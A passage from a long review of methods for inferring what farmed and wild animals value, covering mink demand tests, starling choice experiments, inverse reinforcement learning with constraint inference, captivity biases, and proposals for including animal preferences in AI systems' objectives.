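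The manuscript *The welfare of fur-farmed mink* describes an experiment in which eight male and eight female mink each lived alone in an ordinary farm cage with food, water and a nest box, connected to seven compartments of about the same size. One compartment gave access to a pool about 1.5 by 0.5 metres, filled to a depth of 20 cm. Five others held a raised platform at the top of a 2-metre vertical tunnel, new objects such as traffic cones that the researchers changed every day, a second nest made of hay, toys to chew, and a plastic tunnel. The seventh was empty, to show how much the mink valued extra space alone. The researchers weighted each compartment's one-way door with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25 kg for a week at a time.

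They calculated elasticity and three other measures. *Reservation price* is the heaviest door that a mink would push to reach a resource. *Total expenditure* is all the effort it spent on that resource. *Consumer surplus* is the area under the curve of visits against door weight, which reflects how much more effort the mink would have made than it had to. The pool ranked first on all four. In a conference abstract, *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, the same team reports that the measures generally agreed, although baseline costs affected elasticity, as with the platform.

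The researchers then shut seven males and seven females out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. It rose by 50% when the mink had no food and by 34% when they had no pool. Losing the second nest or the empty compartment didn't raise it. This is useful because it checks how hard the mink worked for each resource against something other than choice, and the mink reacted to losing the resource they had worked harder to reach.

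Mason and colleagues go further and call the response to losing the pool indistinguishable from the response to losing food. The manuscript reports the difference as not significant, with a t value of 2.47. For a paired test on 14 animals, that value would normally mean p ≈ 0.03, so either the t value or the conclusion is probably wrong. The rise above baseline after losing the pool doesn't depend on this comparison.

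Another drawback of cortisol is that it also helps the body release energy for movement. The mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool also tended to become more active (a correlation of 0.70), so exercise could account for some of the rise. The European Food Safety Authority's 2025 opinion on fur farming, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, advises interpreting cortisol together with behaviour and health.

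The same opinion shows that a ranking depends on what the experimenter offers. In two other studies, mink kept working for both open water and a running wheel but spent more time in the wheel, which Mason and colleagues didn't offer. Their mink put a low value on the empty compartment, but the Authority's experts note that it was very small, so the result doesn't show that mink are indifferent to space.

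Vinke (2008) reports that most mink will work hard for a swimming bath but some never use one, and suggests that the motivation to swim is probably not inborn but develops once a mink has encountered water. If so, taking away a pool could distress a mink that would not have missed swimming if it had never had one. Kornum, Röcklinsberg and Gjerris (2017), in *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science*, find that demand tests consistently show that mink place a high value on swimming water, while other kinds of study give contrary evidence. For example, the Authority found no consistent evidence that open water reduces repetitive pacing and similar behaviour, possibly because the studies used different kinds of pool.

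The effort a mink makes to reach water is good evidence that it wants to swim. The evidence is mixed on whether every farmed mink suffers without water to swim in.

### Choosing a place by what happened there

Some experiences are hard to offer as an immediate choice. A painkiller takes time to work, so a hen can't compare having it with not having it when she chooses. Researchers can use *conditioned place preference* instead. They give her the drug in a striped compartment on some days and a harmless injection in a plain compartment on others. Later, without any injections, they let her move between the two and see whether she spends more time in the striped one than she did before training.

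In a conditioned place preference test, the experimenter varies which experience goes with which place, then measures how long the animal spends in each place. A hen who spends more time in one place has probably found something good about what happened there. But the test doesn't measure how much she would give up for that experience, and a hen who shows no preference may have forgotten which place was which. The test also measures attraction to a cue, so it is subject to Berridge's point that an animal can want something without liking it.

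Jeffrey Rushen used a related test of avoidance to check some veterinarians' claim that running a pulsed, low-voltage current through a sheep's body to keep it still made shearing less distressing. He trained sheep to move along a runway to a pen where he restrained them with or without the current. Over repeated trials, the sheep that got the current became harder to move along the runway, which is strong evidence against the claim.

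### Do animals choose consistently?

Every method so far assumes that an option's value to the animal doesn't depend on what else is available. Under softmax choice, this means that adding an option doesn't change how often the animal picks one existing option relative to another, which economists call the *constant-ratio rule*. If a hen picks litter four times as often as wire, and the experimenter adds a third type of flooring that she picks in 20% of trials, she should pick litter in 64% and wire in 16%. A weaker requirement, *regularity*, is that adding an option should never make her pick an existing one more often.

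Some foraging birds seem to break such rules. In one experiment, rufous hummingbirds chose between a flower with a small volume of strong nectar and one with a larger volume of weaker nectar. When the experimenters added a third flower that was worse than both, the birds' preference for the larger volume grew. In another experiment, grey jays chose between one raisin a short way down a tube and three raisins further in, which should feel riskier to reach. Jays that had previously chosen between two single raisins went for the three more often than jays that had previously chosen between one raisin and three.

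*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) proposed a simpler explanation. People can be told about their options, but birds have to learn about them by eating, and some options leave them hungrier than others. By the time of the test, the jays offered only single raisins had collected about 25, compared with about 62 for the others, and may have taken more risk because they had less food stored.

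Schuck-Paim and colleagues gave starlings a choice between a larger amount of food after a longer wait and a smaller amount after a shorter one. They also used two decoy options, each giving half as much food per second of waiting as the main options. One decoy left the birds better fed than the other. In a first experiment, they left out the decoys and used extra food to imitate this difference. The less well-fed birds preferred the larger, slower option more strongly (p < 0.008), so hunger alone could shift the choice.

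They then trained two groups of six birds with the decoys. In the first group, the decoys affected how much the birds ate, and their choices appeared to break regularity (p = 0.049) and the constant-ratio rule (p = 0.039). But these violations appeared only when the researchers compared choices from different treatments, in which the birds had eaten different amounts. Within a treatment, adding the decoy to a choice made no significant difference. In the second group, the researchers evened out the birds' intake with extra food, and the violations disappeared.

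The experiment had only six birds per group, so it could have missed a small effect of the decoys themselves. The explanations for the jays and hummingbirds are also tentative, because nobody had controlled what those birds ate. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency, but their experiment shows that researchers who see an animal's choices change should check its internal state before concluding that it has no stable preferences.

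Another case is harder to explain as a mistake about the odds. *Irrational choice and the value of information* reports that starlings preferred an option that told them early whether food was coming, even when it was a poor way to get food. The birds knew what the signals meant, because they chose accordingly when offered the signals directly. In 83–89% of trials they picked the signal that promised food over one that meant a 50% chance of it, and they picked the signal that meant no food in only 4–6%. The researchers suggest that starlings value such information because in the wild they could act on it. A reward function based only on food would mispredict these birds' choices, however many choices it was fitted to.

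Speed can also be a sign of preference. In the Y-maze tests that Poultry Hub (2012) describes, laying hens chose between dust and contact with other hens about equally often, but they were quicker when they chose dust. A model fitted only to the choices would give both about the same reward. The difference in speed suggests that the hens valued dust more, though a hen might also run to the dust because she knows exactly what she will do there.

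### What a price can fix

Prices help with the problem of scale from the first example of the hen. Suppose she chooses between litter and wire, and the litter is behind a weighted door. Her log-odds of choosing litter are

c × (r − k × w)

where c is her choice consistency, r the advantage of litter over wire, w the weight of the door and k the effort of pushing each kilogram. She picks litter in 80% of trials when the door has no weight and in 50% when it weighs 1 kg. At 50% the log-odds are zero, so r equals the effort of pushing 1 kg, whatever c is. A hen who chose twice as consistently would pick litter in 94% of trials with no weight, but she would also be at 50% with 1 kg.

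If the same hen is evenly split about a nest box behind a 2 kg door, the experimenter can say that the hen values the nest box more than the litter, in a unit that comes from her own behaviour. Saying that she values it twice as much is riskier, because pushing 2 kg may be more than twice as hard as pushing 1 kg. Comparing two hens is riskier still, since a door that is easy for one may exhaust the other. The scale's zero point also remains unknown.

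Changing how hard a hen must work to reach litter deliberately changes her environment, which the identification theorems showed to be useful. Varying the effort still can't show whether she values her minutes on the litter or the act of stepping onto it, but varying the length of a visit would help. If each minute matters equally, ten minutes should be worth up to five times as much effort as two, whereas a hen who mostly enjoys the first moments would work nearly as hard for two minutes as for ten.

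Recording movements yields more data in less time than preference tests do. Mason and colleagues needed six weeks to test each resource at six levels of effort, while Jha and colleagues recorded thousands of steps from each mouse in a few hours. A track also shows what an animal does between visits, how its goals alternate, and whether it seeks things that nobody thought to include in a test. Pigs, for example, are strongly attracted to straw for foraging, hardly care about it while using a feeder, and seek or avoid it as bedding depending on the temperature. Measuring only the average effort they make to reach straw would miss these differences.

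### A pen with doors and cameras

A limited search of preprints posted since June 2024 found no study that fits an IRL model to preference tests, demand tests or farm records, though one may exist in older papers or veterinary journals. The closest experiments are laboratory tasks, such as the mice choosing between two water spouts, but they were designed to study decision-making rather than how the animals would like to live.

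A first study could use hens, because the equipment is simple and there are decades of preference tests to compare against. Each hen would live for several weeks in a pen with compartments for litter, a nest box, perches and contact with other hens. As in the mink study, one compartment would be empty. Cameras would record her position all day. Wang and colleagues could calculate rewards only where they had divided behaviour into discrete states, so it would make sense to divide the pen into a few dozen zones rather than model every step.

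The researchers would vary the door weights, the length of visits and the layout of the passages in random order, so that they don't mistake the effects of a hen getting stronger or older for effects of door weight. Using several layouts could help them predict behaviour in new ones. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that a reward can predict behaviour in a new environment, even when researchers haven't fully identified it, if the environments already studied differ enough in how actions lead to new states. The researchers would also record what the hen eats and when she last used each compartment. On some days they would even out her food intake, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues did, to separate a change in preference from a change in hunger.

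Researchers could also choose each test by how much they expect to learn from it. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is mainly about training a program to act well from an expert's demonstrations, but it includes a method for when researchers want to know the reward itself, as they might when studying animal behaviour. This method picks the starting point from which the animal's next movements should, on average, most reduce uncertainty about its reward.

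The same calculation works for door weights. Suppose researchers think litter is equally likely to be worth 1 kg or 3 kg to a hen, and 1 kg corresponds to one unit of log-odds. With no weight on the door, she would choose litter 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so one trial provides about 0.07 bits of information on average. A 2 kg door changes those figures to 27% and 73% and more than doubles the average information, to about 0.16 bits. In welfare research, the method may lead researchers to test a hen in places she already avoids, to find out how bad they are, so they would need to limit what they put her through.

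The fitted model would give each compartment a reward for each internal state, expressed in kilograms of door weight. To test whether data on the hens' movements had improved the model, the researchers could leave out the heaviest doors when fitting it, then use it to predict the heaviest door each hen would open. They should compare its predictions with those of a much simpler rule, such as ranking the compartments by how much time she spends in them. If the simple rule does as well, there is little reason to trust the extra detail in the fitted rewards.

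Finally, researchers could close one compartment at a time for a day, as Mason and colleagues did, and record the hen's behaviour, health and stress hormones. A model might correctly predict how hard she will work to reach each compartment and still fail this test. For example, it might give the nest box a low reward because she uses it only briefly each day, even though she becomes very agitated if she can't get in to lay.

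## What does captivity do to the preferences that are inferred?

Before the hens entered that pen, people would have reared them in one kind of housing, fed them on one schedule and decided which compartments to build. The same goes for most of the animals in the studies so far, apart from the wild seabirds. Captivity can distort an inferred reward in four ways: it removes options, it makes some options familiar and others strange, it creates or removes needs, and it can change behaviour so much that an animal's movements no longer reflect what it wants.

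### A door that is usually shut

A hen walks up to the door of a litter area 100 times. The door is open on 10 of those approaches, and she goes through on 8 of them. A model that ignores whether the door is open uses her overall entry rate of 8%, which gives litter log-odds of ln(0.08 / 0.92) = −2.44 and looks like a strong dislike. A model that includes the door counts only the 10 approaches on which she has a choice. She enters on 80% of those, so the log-odds are +1.39, the same as for the hen who likes litter in the opening example.

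The two models also differ in what they predict if the farmer props the door open permanently. The first predicts that the animal will go in on 8% of approaches, and the second predicts 80%.

If the camera shows the hen but not the door, her entries alone can't settle which model is right:

| Door open on | She enters, when it is open, on | Log-odds for litter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of approaches | 8% | −2.44 |
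| 20% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 16% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 80% | +1.39 |

All four rows have the same 8 entries in 100 approaches. A sensor on the door is an easy remedy, but only if the observer knows that the door is the barrier. The barrier might instead be a dominant hen who stands in the gap, or a smell that people can't detect.

### Inferring the barriers as well

Some engineers try to infer such barriers from behaviour. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) take a reward function as given and start with a map of the environment that leaves out the barriers. They use maximum entropy to calculate which routes the agent should take if nothing stood in its way. Then they look for places, actions or features that the agent should have used often but never did.

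A hen might have three routes to her feeder. Given her reward, the model predicts that she will take the gap in the fence on 60% of trips, a passage on 30% and the long way round on 10%. In 20 recorded trips she uses the passage 15 times, the long way 5 times and the gap never. If the program treats the gap as closed, the predicted shares for the passage and the long way rise to 75% and 25%. Each recorded trip becomes 2.5 times as probable, so the full record becomes about 90 million times as probable. The program can't treat the passage as closed, because she used it. At each step, the program adds the constraint that rules out the largest share of predicted behaviour without contradicting the record, and it repeats the search until the improvement falls below a chosen threshold.

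Scobee and Sastry tested this on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The program correctly detected an obstacle in the middle of the space, although it missed some blocked squares and marked three squares wrongly. To get the reward function, they had first recorded people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. For a caged hen, this would require a recording of her without the cage, which few researchers have.

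Without it, the method runs into the problem in the table. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Researchers therefore generally assume they know the rewards and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents this search with an explicit penalty for each added constraint. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends Scobee and Sastry's method by representing the constraints with a neural network, but it too needs the reward in advance.

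Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to infer preferences and constraints together. They simulated two kinds of walker on a small grid, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks, and made the water squares impassable for both. Their program received 20 routes that weren't labelled by walker. It sorted the routes into two groups, fitted a set of preferences to each, and looked for squares that, if impassable, would make the routes of both groups more probable overall. Over 50 repetitions, an average of 87% of the squares it marked as impassable were correct, and it found 96% of the impassable squares.

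The idea could help with a flock. If hens with very different habits all avoid one corner, a barrier becomes a more likely explanation than a preference. This is far from certain, though, because hens have many preferences in common. The program's threshold also has to distinguish barriers from preferences. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the program will treat a square that the walkers merely disliked as a wall.

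In their simulation, the program gave water a negative weight for both walkers, which agreed with the simulation's settings. But neither walker could ever step on water, so a walker who loved it would have left the same kind of routes, and no threshold can fix that problem.

Neither method suits the litter door. Scobee and Sastry's method requires every recorded route to respect any constraint it infers, so it cannot infer that the door was closed when the hen entered eight times. Shah and colleagues' method also infers only absolute prohibitions, and they have tested it only in simulated grids.

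### Places the animal has never been

If a hen has spent her life on a wire floor, there is no data on how she behaves on litter. If she couldn't have reached any litter, a model can give it a reward of −100, 0 or 100 and predict the same movements, because litter doesn't affect the rewards she can expect. A program will still estimate a reward for litter if its map includes litter, but that estimate comes from the modeller's assumptions.

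Suppose the hen has chosen among three wire floors with softness scores of 1, 2 and 3, and their fitted rewards are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Litter has a softness of 10. A program that pulls rewards towards zero when it has no data will give litter a reward of 0. One that gives similar states similar rewards, as in the worm study, will give it something near 0.6, the reward of the softest wire. One that treats reward as a weight multiplied by softness will give it 2. The hen's choices don't show which value is right, and she may care more about scratching, which no wire floor allows, than about softness.

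If the animal could have reached the litter but never did, its absence is evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the model predicted a visit. If the model predicted a visit on 5% of opportunities, the chance of no visits in 100 opportunities is about 0.6%. If it predicted 0.1%, the chance is about 90%, so the absence is almost no evidence. The same effect appears in Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, where the program did not detect that one diagonal move was forbidden, because the move led away from the goal and nobody would have made it anyway.

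A program that can mark anything as forbidden will explain the record best by marking everything the animal didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping early. Shah and colleagues' program still marked several ordinary squares as forbidden because neither walker had passed through them, and it made more such errors when it had very few routes to learn from.

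More recording in the same cage won't show how an animal values that cage compared with other places. For example, Zhang and colleagues' method for pairs of mice compares each move a mouse makes only with other moves in the same arena.

A missing option can also hide what matters most to an animal. Dawkins (1978), in *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, found that hens preferred larger cages to smaller ones but chose a small cage with a grass floor over a larger one with a wire floor. On a farm where every cage has a wire floor, a researcher could discover the preference for space but not the stronger one for grass.

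### Options that change each other's value

Adding the missing option may also change the values inferred for the existing options. Bateson (2004), in *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests*, gives an example from the mink that worked hard for a pool but little for toys. If both are outlets for play, mink without a pool might value toys much more, and the low value for toys would apply only to mink with a pool. The raised platform may have been more valuable because of the pool, since the mink tended to dry off there. Without a pool, they might hardly use it.

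Bateson also describes how a third option could change which of two others an animal prefers, if animals rank options on each measure instead of adding up their scores. Straw might score 40 for comfort and 20 for warmth, and shavings 20 and 40. Their totals are equal, and so are their ranks, since each comes first on one measure and second on the other. If paper is added, scoring 30 and 10, shavings drop to third for comfort but straw stays second for warmth, so straw ranks higher overall. It is uncertain whether animals choose this way. Schuck-Paim and colleagues' starlings seemed to break the usual rules of choice only when their hunger differed.

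Mere habit can have a similar effect. Suppose a hen chooses her favourite floor on 60% of trials and on the rest follows a habit, such as always going left. The experimenter shuffles the floors' positions, so habit takes her to each floor equally often. With two floors, she picks the favourite 80% of the time and the other 20%. With three, she picks the favourite 73% of the time and each of the others 13%. The log-odds of her picking the favourite over the other original floor rise from 1.39 to 1.70, and someone fitting a softmax model would conclude that her preference had grown.

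### What hens chose when the run was new

Dawkins's comparison of cages with outdoor runs in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977) also tested the effect of rearing, because some of her hens had lived in battery cages and others outside. The hens clearly preferred the run overall, but this preference depended strongly on their past experience. Hens that had been living outside chose the run consistently and by a wide margin. The caged hens chose it too, but only "once initial unfamiliarity with the run has been overcome".

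She gave more detail in a 1985 essay, *The Scientific Basis for Assessing Suffering in Animals*. The hens started in the middle of a corridor, where they could see the cage at one end and the run at the other. Most of the caged hens went to the run on their first choice. A few went to the cage, probably because they were used to it and didn't seem to know what the run was. After a few minutes in the run, those hens also chose it by their second or third choice.

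Accounts differ on how common the initial bias toward the cage was. Fraser and Matthews, citing a 1980 book by Dawkins, write that caged hens tended to pick the cage at first. The accounts agree that the bias disappeared within minutes.

If the researchers had tested each hen only once, they would have recorded some hens as preferring cages. A recording of caged hens at home would be even worse evidence of their preferences, because the hens would have no alternative to the cage.

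Other preferences take longer to change. Fraser and Matthews describe an experiment in which sows lived for three weeks in an apparatus with several kinds of floor. At first the sows strongly preferred familiar concrete to metal and plastic. The preference faded over several weeks, perhaps because a heavy animal needs practice before she trusts a new surface enough to walk, lie down and get up on it. A one-day test would have measured mostly the sows' caution about unfamiliar floors.

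### Needs that the keeper creates

The labyrinth mice looked for water because experimenters had kept them short of it. A "water" reward fitted to their behaviour describes thirsty mice, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of how much water usually matters to a mouse.

Limits on time can have the same effect as limits on food or water. Fraser and Matthews describe another of Dawkins's experiments, in which hens had access to food and litter for only eight, four or two hours a day. The hens spent considerable time on the litter when they had eight hours, but cut back on it to eat when they had two. In an invented example, a hen who needs 90 minutes to eat might spend three hours on litter in a long session and 30 minutes in a short one. Her time on litter would fall from twice her eating time to a third of it, although she likes litter as much as before.

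In a place preference test, hunger can also hide any preference based on what happened in each compartment. Animals that are chronically short of food may head for whichever compartment they haven't just been housed in, apparently to look for food there.

Captivity also removes needs. A hen with a full feeder has no reason to work for food, so a model of her day would give food a low reward, which could make it seem unimportant to her. If the litter door stays shut for hours at a time, that may create a need by making her especially keen to go in when it opens, so 80% could overstate how often she would go in if it were always open.

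Bateson recommends testing animals whose condition and surroundings are as close as possible to those of the captive animals whose welfare is in question. This advice is sensible for a farmer choosing between two cages but poor for someone asking whether the animals should be in cages, because the test would reproduce the needs and habits that cages create.

### When confinement changes the behaviour itself

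Some captive animals repeat the same movement for long periods with no obvious purpose. These movements are called stereotypies, and pacing is a common one. Suppose a mink paces between the two ends of its cage, and when it is at either end, it sets off for the other on 95% of time steps. A model in which reward depends only on location can't explain this. The two ends are equally attractive, so the model predicts that the mink will set off only half the time. If actions can have rewards of their own, crossing the cage gets log-odds of 2.94, more than twice the figure for litter from the hen that chooses it 80% of the time. Taken literally, this means the mink strongly prefers pacing to staying where it is.

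In her essay, Dawkins compares a fox briefly caught in a thicket with a fox that has spent a long time in a small bare cage, repeatedly moving back and forth. She thinks the second might justifiably be described as suffering, but says it is hard to know where to draw the line without further evidence. IRL can't supply that evidence, since it has no category for behaviour that an animal performs because it can't do something else.

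Confinement can also lead animals to do too little. In experiments in the 1960s, Martin Seligman, Steven Maier and their colleagues gave dogs electric shocks that the dogs could not stop. Later, many of these dogs failed to escape from shocks even though they only had to jump a low barrier, which other dogs soon learned to do. The researchers called this learned helplessness. A reward function fitted to the dogs' behaviour at the barrier would suggest that they hardly minded the shocks.

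The formula for the hen and the mealworms can model this, with the log-odds of trying equal to c × (b × r − e). If c is 1, the reward of reaching litter is 3 and the effort of pushing the door is 1.6, a hen who is sure that the door will open tries it 80% of the time. After months of pushing at a locked door, she may put the chance at one in ten and try only 21% of the time. If the farmer then unlocks the door, she will be slow to discover the change, like the hen who still expected to be pecked at the feeder.

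However, the belief model may be wrong about the dogs. In 2016, Maier and Seligman revised their theory and argued that passivity is the unlearned reaction to prolonged shock, and that animals learn that they have control. If they are right, a program that infers beliefs could still attribute the dogs' passivity to an expectation of failure that they never formed.

### Do animals have adaptive preferences?

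Philosophers and economists use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people form by getting used to restricted options. Jon Elster made the idea prominent in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen worried that people who have been poor for a long time may say they are content because they have limited their desires to what seems possible. A government that relied on what they said would give the least help to the most deprived people.

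Part of the concept applies easily to animals. Restricted options can shape what an animal chooses, and experimenters can check whether the choice changes when the restriction ends. The few hens who first chose the cage did so because their options had been restricted, and they chose differently once the restriction ended.

But the hens don't resemble the fox, who knew what grapes were and lowered his opinion of them. Ignorance of the run and wariness explain the hens' first choice well enough, and once they knew what the run was, nothing suggested that they had talked themselves out of wanting it. Similarly, if mink that have never encountered a pool don't miss one, they may never have formed the desire, rather than having adapted to losing it.

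A closer animal equivalent would be a hen that had litter, lost it, and afterwards valued it less. An experimenter could measure the heaviest door that hens will push to reach litter, keep them on wire for several months, let them get used to litter again, and repeat the test. A second group would keep their litter throughout, to control for age and strength. If the deprived hens would now push only lighter doors, something like adaptation would have happened. If they would push heavier ones, deprivation would have strengthened their desire for litter, as it does with food.

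The concept also fits animals badly in one respect. Many writers distrust adaptive preferences because the person would reject them on reflection, or because they conflict with her deeper values, but nobody can ask a hen to reflect on how she was reared. The remaining suspicion is that a keeper could manufacture consent by rearing animals to choose whatever he plans to give them.

That suspicion matters more for some decisions than for others. A hen who has lived indoors for two years and still panics outside after many visits is better off indoors, whatever caused her fear, and her present preference should count in deciding where she lives. It should count for very little in deciding how to rear the next flock, because those hens don't have the preference yet and the farmer is choosing whether to give it to them.

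### Would wild animals be better evidence?

Wild animals have far more options than captive ones, nobody sets their feeding times, and they grew up where they live. If their surroundings still resemble the ones their species evolved in, their choices should also usually be good for them.

Wild animals' options are still limited, and an observer usually knows less about the limits than a keeper does. Suppose a deer values an hour in a meadow at 2 more than an hour in the wood, but each visit carries a 1% chance of an attack that she values at −300. Overall, the meadow is then worth 1 less to her than the wood, and with a choice consistency of 1 she goes there 27% of the time. An observer whose model leaves out predators would infer that she dislikes the meadow. The farmer's litter door creates the same problem, but wolves are harder to monitor with sensors.

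Scarcity distorts data from wild animals just as food restriction distorts laboratory data. When a bird forages from dawn to dusk in January, its behaviour reflects how hard food is to find, and it may have no time left for anything else it values.

Wild animals can also follow cues that have become misleading. In an *ecological trap*, animals prefer a poor habitat because it has features that once indicated a good one. Mayflies, for example, find water by the polarised light it reflects. Dry asphalt can polarise light in a similar way, so some mayflies lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs die. A reward function fitted to their flights would assign a high reward to roads.

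In other cases, the danger gives no cue that the animal can use. Fraser and Matthews report that many fish swim away from water polluted with copper but generally fail to avoid phenol or selenium, even at concentrations that injure or kill them. Similarly, rats quickly learn to avoid a poisoned food by its flavour but not by its colour or the size of its pellets. An observer who saw fish stay in water polluted with selenium would be wrong to infer that they accepted the risk.

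Farm animals often have no wild population to study. Bateson notes that artificial selection may have eroded domestic animals' ability to choose what is good for them. A chicken bred for meat has a different appetite and different legs from her wild relatives, so their reward function, even if someone could infer it, would differ from hers.

Wild behaviour is more useful as a source of options to test. Fraser and Matthews suggest that sows prefer to give birth in places that probably resemble the nest sites they would seek in nature. Someone who had watched free-living pigs would know to offer a sheltered site and nesting material, which a researcher who had only seen pigs on concrete might not think of.

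### More options and more trials

Dawkins's work with hens suggests that much of this bias can be corrected, since a few minutes in the run were enough to undo the effect of living in a cage. Researchers could rear some animals in each kind of housing, let all of them try every option, and repeat the test until their choices stop changing. If groups with different histories end up choosing alike, familiarity probably isn't driving the result. Researchers could also vary how hungry the animals are and how long each option stays open, then report a range of rewards instead of one.

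This works best for familiarity and for needs that the experimenter controls. It helps less with missing options, because even a well-equipped pen contains only what somebody thought to put there. It may also do little for an animal whose rearing has changed her permanently. A hen who grew up without perches may never become good at using them, in which case her choices would still partly reflect that lack of skill after a hundred trials.

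The preferences measured in a generous pen may also depend on which options it offers. If the mink value toys less when they have a pool, their ranking in a pen with both won't predict what they want in a cage with neither. A farmer who can afford only toys needs a test without a pool, though that test wouldn't show that the mink would rather swim.

Repeated testing can also harm the animal. A hen who has learned to like the run and then goes back to a bare cage may be worse off than one who never left the cage, so anyone who tests hens this way should decide beforehand where the hens will live afterwards.

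## How could an inferred animal reward enter an AI system's objective?

Suppose a computer runs a barn for laying hens. It controls the lights, the feeders and the doors to the litter, and it has an *AI objective*, which is whatever people have trained or instructed it to pursue or respect. For now, the objective is cheap eggs and few dead birds. Researchers have also fitted a reward function to the hens, using varied pens, weighted doors and plenty of time for the birds to get used to both. People could put that function into the computer's objective in several ways, which can lead the computer to run the barn quite differently.

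### Does the hen count, or only the people who care about her?

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They would learn those preferences largely from what people do, ask permission when unsure, carry out trial runs and accept correction. In one of his examples, a domestic robot finds the refrigerator empty and cooks the family cat for the children, because it understands the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value to the family. The example leaves out the cat's own preferences, and a robot that learned the family's preferences perfectly would spare the cat only because the family was fond of it.

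Russell also suggests that machines could learn what people like from how they have arranged the world, such as by putting carpets on floors and vases in the middle of tables. By the same reasoning, a battery cage is evidence of the preferences of the people who bought it rather than the hen's, because the hen had no part in arranging it.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret (2023) reports two arguments from Russell's book for leaving animals out of the objective. The first is that people care about animals, so a machine that served human preferences would look after animals to the extent that people care about them, and probably with more foresight than people show. The second is that building a machine that cared about animals directly would be hard to justify, because it would care about them more than people do.

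How well this protects a hen depends on how much people care about hens. Suppose litter makes people worse off by 10 and the hens better off by 50, assuming both can be measured on one scale. If people give the hens' benefit a tenth of the weight they give their own, it counts for only 5, and the machine leaves the wire in place. Moret thinks factory farming is a reason not to expect people to give animals much more weight than that. The paper compares Russell's kind of arrangement with a machine that served only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it. Those people might be generous on reflection, but nobody left out would want to depend on their generosity.

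Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers who want a machine to follow a group's values must first decide three things: who belongs to the group (standing), how to find out what each member values (measurement) and how to combine the results (aggregation). They can't leave these decisions to the machine, because its answers would depend on how they set it up. Similarly, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

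Baum applies this to livestock, which robots already manage in some places. Robots that learned their values only from people could continue the present treatment, or make it worse because they would replace farmhands who feel sympathy for the animals. Robots that also learned from the animals might find ways to treat them better without producing less food, although they might also conclude that the animals should go free.

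Baum is pessimistic about measurement. Machines could monitor a cow's behaviour or scan her brain, but their designers don't know what it is like to be a cow and would need sweeping assumptions to interpret the results. Even people are hard to measure, and Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which estimates of people's yearly discount rates for future gains and losses ranged from −6% to infinity. So the paper sets out the decisions designers face but doesn't offer a procedure for making them.

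Evidence that animals suffer can't by itself settle whether they should have standing either. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* points out that someone could, without contradiction, accept that animals feel pain and give that pain no moral weight, though the commenter calls this position cold and heartless.

### Giving the machine the raw data

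Ziesche (2021) argues in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* that AI systems would be better custodians of animals than people are. People want animals' meat, milk, eggs and land, which biases their conclusions about animal welfare. They also know little about how to secure that welfare, especially in the wild. Ziesche's main proposal is therefore to give AI systems raw data and let them analyse it. The data would include readings from implanted microchips, images from camera traps and satellites, stress hormone levels and perhaps one day brain activity.

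Ziesche mentions inverse reinforcement learning in one sentence, beside deep reinforcement learning, as a way of analysing such data, and gives elephants as an example. The elephant study it cites used satellite images to detect and count elephants, and did not try to infer what they wanted. Ziesche doesn't say what the states and actions would be, how the animal is assumed to choose actions, or what to do when several rewards fit the data.

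Later work could fill most of these gaps. But even a more capable system with more footage of the same pen couldn't determine whether a hen likes being on litter or only likes stepping onto it. Raw footage reflects human interests too, because a farmer chose the cage in which the hen formed her habits.

Ziesche assumes, rather than infers from behaviour, that every species prefers to preserve itself, and would instruct AI systems to conserve endangered species. But a species makes no choices from which to infer a preference. A rhinoceros who runs from poachers shows that she wants to get away, not that she wants there to be rhinoceroses in 200 years. A captive breeding programme might serve that second goal but harm her.

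Ziesche leaves two further problems outside the paper's scope: how to combine people's values with those of all animals, and how to build the result into a machine.

### What would a squirrel want if it knew more?

Moret's proposal builds on *coherent extrapolated volition*, an idea that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. In it, a superintelligent machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had developed further together, and then act on the wishes that converged. Moret extends the idea from living humans to every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, including future animals and digital minds.

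The machine would build a detailed model of each individual's mind and then upgrade the model, for example by giving it more knowledge and more time to think, without changing the actual animal. The wishes common to the upgraded models would then guide what the machine did.

This is more of a procedure than Ziesche gives, but it doesn't explain how to achieve the result of each step. IRL could help only with the first step, and a reward and decision rule fitted to a squirrel's movements fall far short of a model of her mind. Moret argues that if engineers can do all this for people, they can probably do it for simpler minds too. That is plausible for copying a mind but less so for upgrading one. A person who learns that a medicine works can want it for that reason. The machine would first have to give the squirrel the idea of medicine, and after enough such additions, it is unclear whether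 the model's wishes would still be hers. Moret accepts that nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel would want, but thinks it is better to include her than to leave her out.

Baum similarly worries that reflection can make people's views worse. He gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after long reflection that it is wrong to have children. Someone also has to decide how long the reflection lasts and whether the minds reflect alone or together.

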